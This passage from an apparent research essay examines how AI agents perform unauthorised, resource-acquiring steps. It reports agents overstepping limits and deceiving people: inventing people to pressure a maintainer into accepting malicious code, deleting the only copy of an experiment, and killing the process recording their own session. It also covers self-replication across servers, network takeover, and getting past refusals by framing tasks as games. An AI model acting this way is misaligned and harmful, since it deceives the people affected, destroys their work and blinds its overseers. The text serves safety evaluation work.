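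In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who approved changes. The volunteer recognized the deception and rejected the code. Other actions were hardly secretive. One agent, for example, left a public message inviting other agents in the test to work with it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

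The agents had little trouble writing code or creating accounts. The plan failed when it depended on deceiving a person who was paying attention. But AISI had told the agents to solve a security challenge and not told them to stay hidden, so the case is poor evidence of how well they could hide if they tried. The agents' weakness at deception may also be shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

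### Expanding

AISI tests whether an agent with access to one part of a network can take over more of it, using simulated company networks that have no active defences. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. In the simple chain model, a 60% success rate over 32 steps corresponds to getting 98.4% of steps right. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

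Air and colleagues tested a different kind of expansion, in which each copy attacks the next target. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three successive servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

A population of copies grows only if each copy produces more than one new copy, on average, before people shut it down, so one successful chain doesn't show that the population would grow. If a copy makes n attempts and each succeeds with probability p, it produces an average of np new copies. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, four attempts would be enough. In the third round of a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 6 of 94 runs succeeded, and at that rate a copy would need 16 attempts.

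Those 94 runs exclude 327 in which the model refused. With refusals counted, a copy would need 71 attempts. Refusal therefore limited growth in that round more than any technical failure after the break-in. But it is unsafe to depend on refusal in an open-weight model, because further training can remove it, and Air and colleagues could often get around it by describing the task as a game or a safety test.

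Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. By that standard, people would respond far too late. However, the copies would also run out of suitable servers. They need servers with powerful graphics processors that are reachable from the internet and easy to break into, and the researchers think finding them would probably be the main obstacle. They did not test whether agents could find such servers.

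### Where ordinary runs go wrong

Studies that examine runs step by step could show whether acquisitive steps fail more often than benign ones, but researchers have mostly used them to answer other questions. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need (eight, for example, to buy headphones for under $200). They then lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and looked at how the failures changed.

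They sorted failures into seven categories:

- not noticing changes in the environment
- misunderstanding instructions
- making false assumptions
- planning badly
- building on earlier errors
- running out of memory
- forgetting a constraint

Planning and memory problems came to dominate as tasks grew longer. An AI judge sorted the failures into seven categories, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones on only 40 runs. The two sets agreed well, but the sample is small for that many categories.

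None of the study's categories covers acting without permission, so an acquisitive step would be counted under another category. Two of the study's examples come close to this. An agent told to change the permissions on all files except the user's own changed them on every file, which the study classes as a misunderstood instruction. Another agent entered an invented name and email address in a form after being told not to make up personal details, which the study classes as a false assumption. An unauthorised purchase would presumably have been classed in a similar way. The absence of acquisitive failures from such a list is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

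*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* looked for harm separately from failure. The researchers studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes. The most common were faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejected, and many of these resulted from earlier problems. The first mistake in a run was most often in reasoning or planning.

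The safety audit found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in almost every case the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one of these, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another, an agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

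Deleting the experiment was a borderline acquisitive step, because disk space is a resource and the agent took it by destroying something it had no permission to destroy. Both the deletion and the assigned task succeeded, so a benchmark that records only the final result would count this run as evidence of reliability. Chen and colleagues find that, throughout research on long tasks, a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and this run is an extreme case of that problem.

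Such actions were uncommon. The 65 identified affected at most 2.6% of runs. The two AI models that judged the audit disagreed more on this question than on others, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Most actions destroyed files or data, and the researchers did not count how many also gained the agent something.

### Whether failures follow slow feedback

The evidence so far fits the hypothesis that agents fail where they cannot quickly tell whether they are succeeding, whoever the work is for. METR reports that agents in its tests completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. Its examples include rebuilding existing programs, making code faster and finding security vulnerabilities. Finding vulnerabilities is as useful to a thief as to a defender. The agents were much weaker where they could not try something, see the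 result and improve on it.

If the hypothesis is right, feedback should matter more than whether a skill belongs to honest work or to theft. The main results can be arranged to check this.

| | Quick, clear feedback | Slow or unclear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Rebuilding programs that would take people weeks | No earnings from $5,000; a shop closed for three days |
| Skills that theft requires | Full control of easy targets in 97% to 100% of Claude runs | Near-chance judgment of how to evade monitors |

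The columns differ much more than the rows, as the hypothesis predicts, but each cell comes from a different experiment with its own tasks and scoring. Tasks with slow feedback also tend to be longer and vaguer, and to depend on other people. Any of these could be the real cause.

The study of hidden failures offers a cleaner comparison, because all its tasks were ordinary work and the same researchers examined them. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software engineering, a failing test reveals the error and a passing test confirms the repair, while the computer-use tasks provided less feedback of this kind. They saw the same overall pattern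 of failure under four different scaffolds. The two sets of tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so feedback probably explains some of the gap but not necessarily all of it.

Air and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that agents fail where feedback is slow. Installing and launching a model produces clear error messages, often within minutes, yet this is where the Claude models failed. In the open-weight runs, the researchers attribute failures at this stage mostly to problems of length: transfers timed out, and agents ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Opus 4.6 also overcame most of the difficulty that had defeated Opus 4.5, although the feedback had not changed. Slow feedback may predict where agents are weak at a given time, but it is little help in predicting how long they will stay weak.

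The hypothesis also needs amending for steps that someone is trying to prevent. METR's observation covers domains where trial and error is difficult or risky, and even clear feedback is useful only if the agent is still able to try again. If a step succeeds 20% of the time, an agent with permission to make ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success. If the agent lacks permission and half of all failures end the campaign, its chance of success is only 33%, by the earlier formula for repeated attempts.

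So whether a step is acquisitive does matter, but indirectly. Lack of permission makes each mistake more serious for the agent, but only where somebody is watching, and it doesn't make the agent less skilled. This would explain why agents do so well against undefended test networks and so badly against monitors. It also implies that the protection at acquisitive steps comes largely from the defenders, and that an unmonitored system gets very little of it.

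### What a matched comparison would need

None of these studies compares the same operation with and without permission, and unmatched comparisons are easy to misread. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target computer. In their own tests, the much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of the 30 runs in which it had taken control by breaking in. The model, the software and the task all differed between the two experiments, so the lower success rate does not show that agents make worse use of stolen access than of granted access.

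Giving one agent the same tasks under two descriptions would avoid this problem. Suppose an agent completed 30% of a set of coding tasks when told the work was for one purpose, and 20% when told it was for another. If the gap persisted over enough runs, it would have to come from how the agent responded to the description, because the tasks and their difficulty would be identical.

A study of acquisitive steps could keep the operation fixed in the same way and change only whether the instructions allow or forbid it. An agent might have to renew access to a server, buy an hour of computing or copy a file to another machine, with the same commands, software and test of success in both versions. To separate the effect of permission from the other explanations, the researchers would also vary whether the agent learned the result at once or hours later and whether a monitor was present, for a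 total of eight versions of each task.

Measuring whether failures fall on benign or acquisitive steps requires counting attempts separately from successes. An agent's chance of completing a step is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of Air and colleagues' 82 runs, or 15%. It refused in 46 runs and succeeded in a third of the other 36. The 15% figure therefore reflects both refusal and inability, and a change of wording could remove the refusals without affecting the model's ability.

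Counting only the runs where the agent attempted the step would create a different bias. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 65% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it attempts every permitted step, it will succeed 80% of the time. If it attempts forbidden steps only when the task is easy, it will succeed at 95% of those attempts and appear more skilled at forbidden steps than at permitted ones. The researchers could avoid this by having a user tell the agent to take the forbidden step in some runs and leaving the choice to the agent in others. The first set would mainly measure skill and refusal, and the second would show what the agent does unprompted.

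Unprompted testing would require many runs. Detecting a drop in success from 80% to 70% takes about 290 independent attempts at each version, by the usual statistical standards. If the agent takes the forbidden step in one run out of ten, getting 290 attempts at a single version takes 2,900 runs. The attempt rate would depend on the pressure the agent was under. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure, whereas AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

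The hardest part would be making the lack of permission believable. Researchers cannot let agents steal from real companies, so they would have to own every server and account in the experiment. An agent that worked this out might treat the forbidden version as permitted, as Mythos 5 may have done when it wrote that its targets were simulated, though they were real. The two versions would then produce similar results even if permission matters outside the laboratory.
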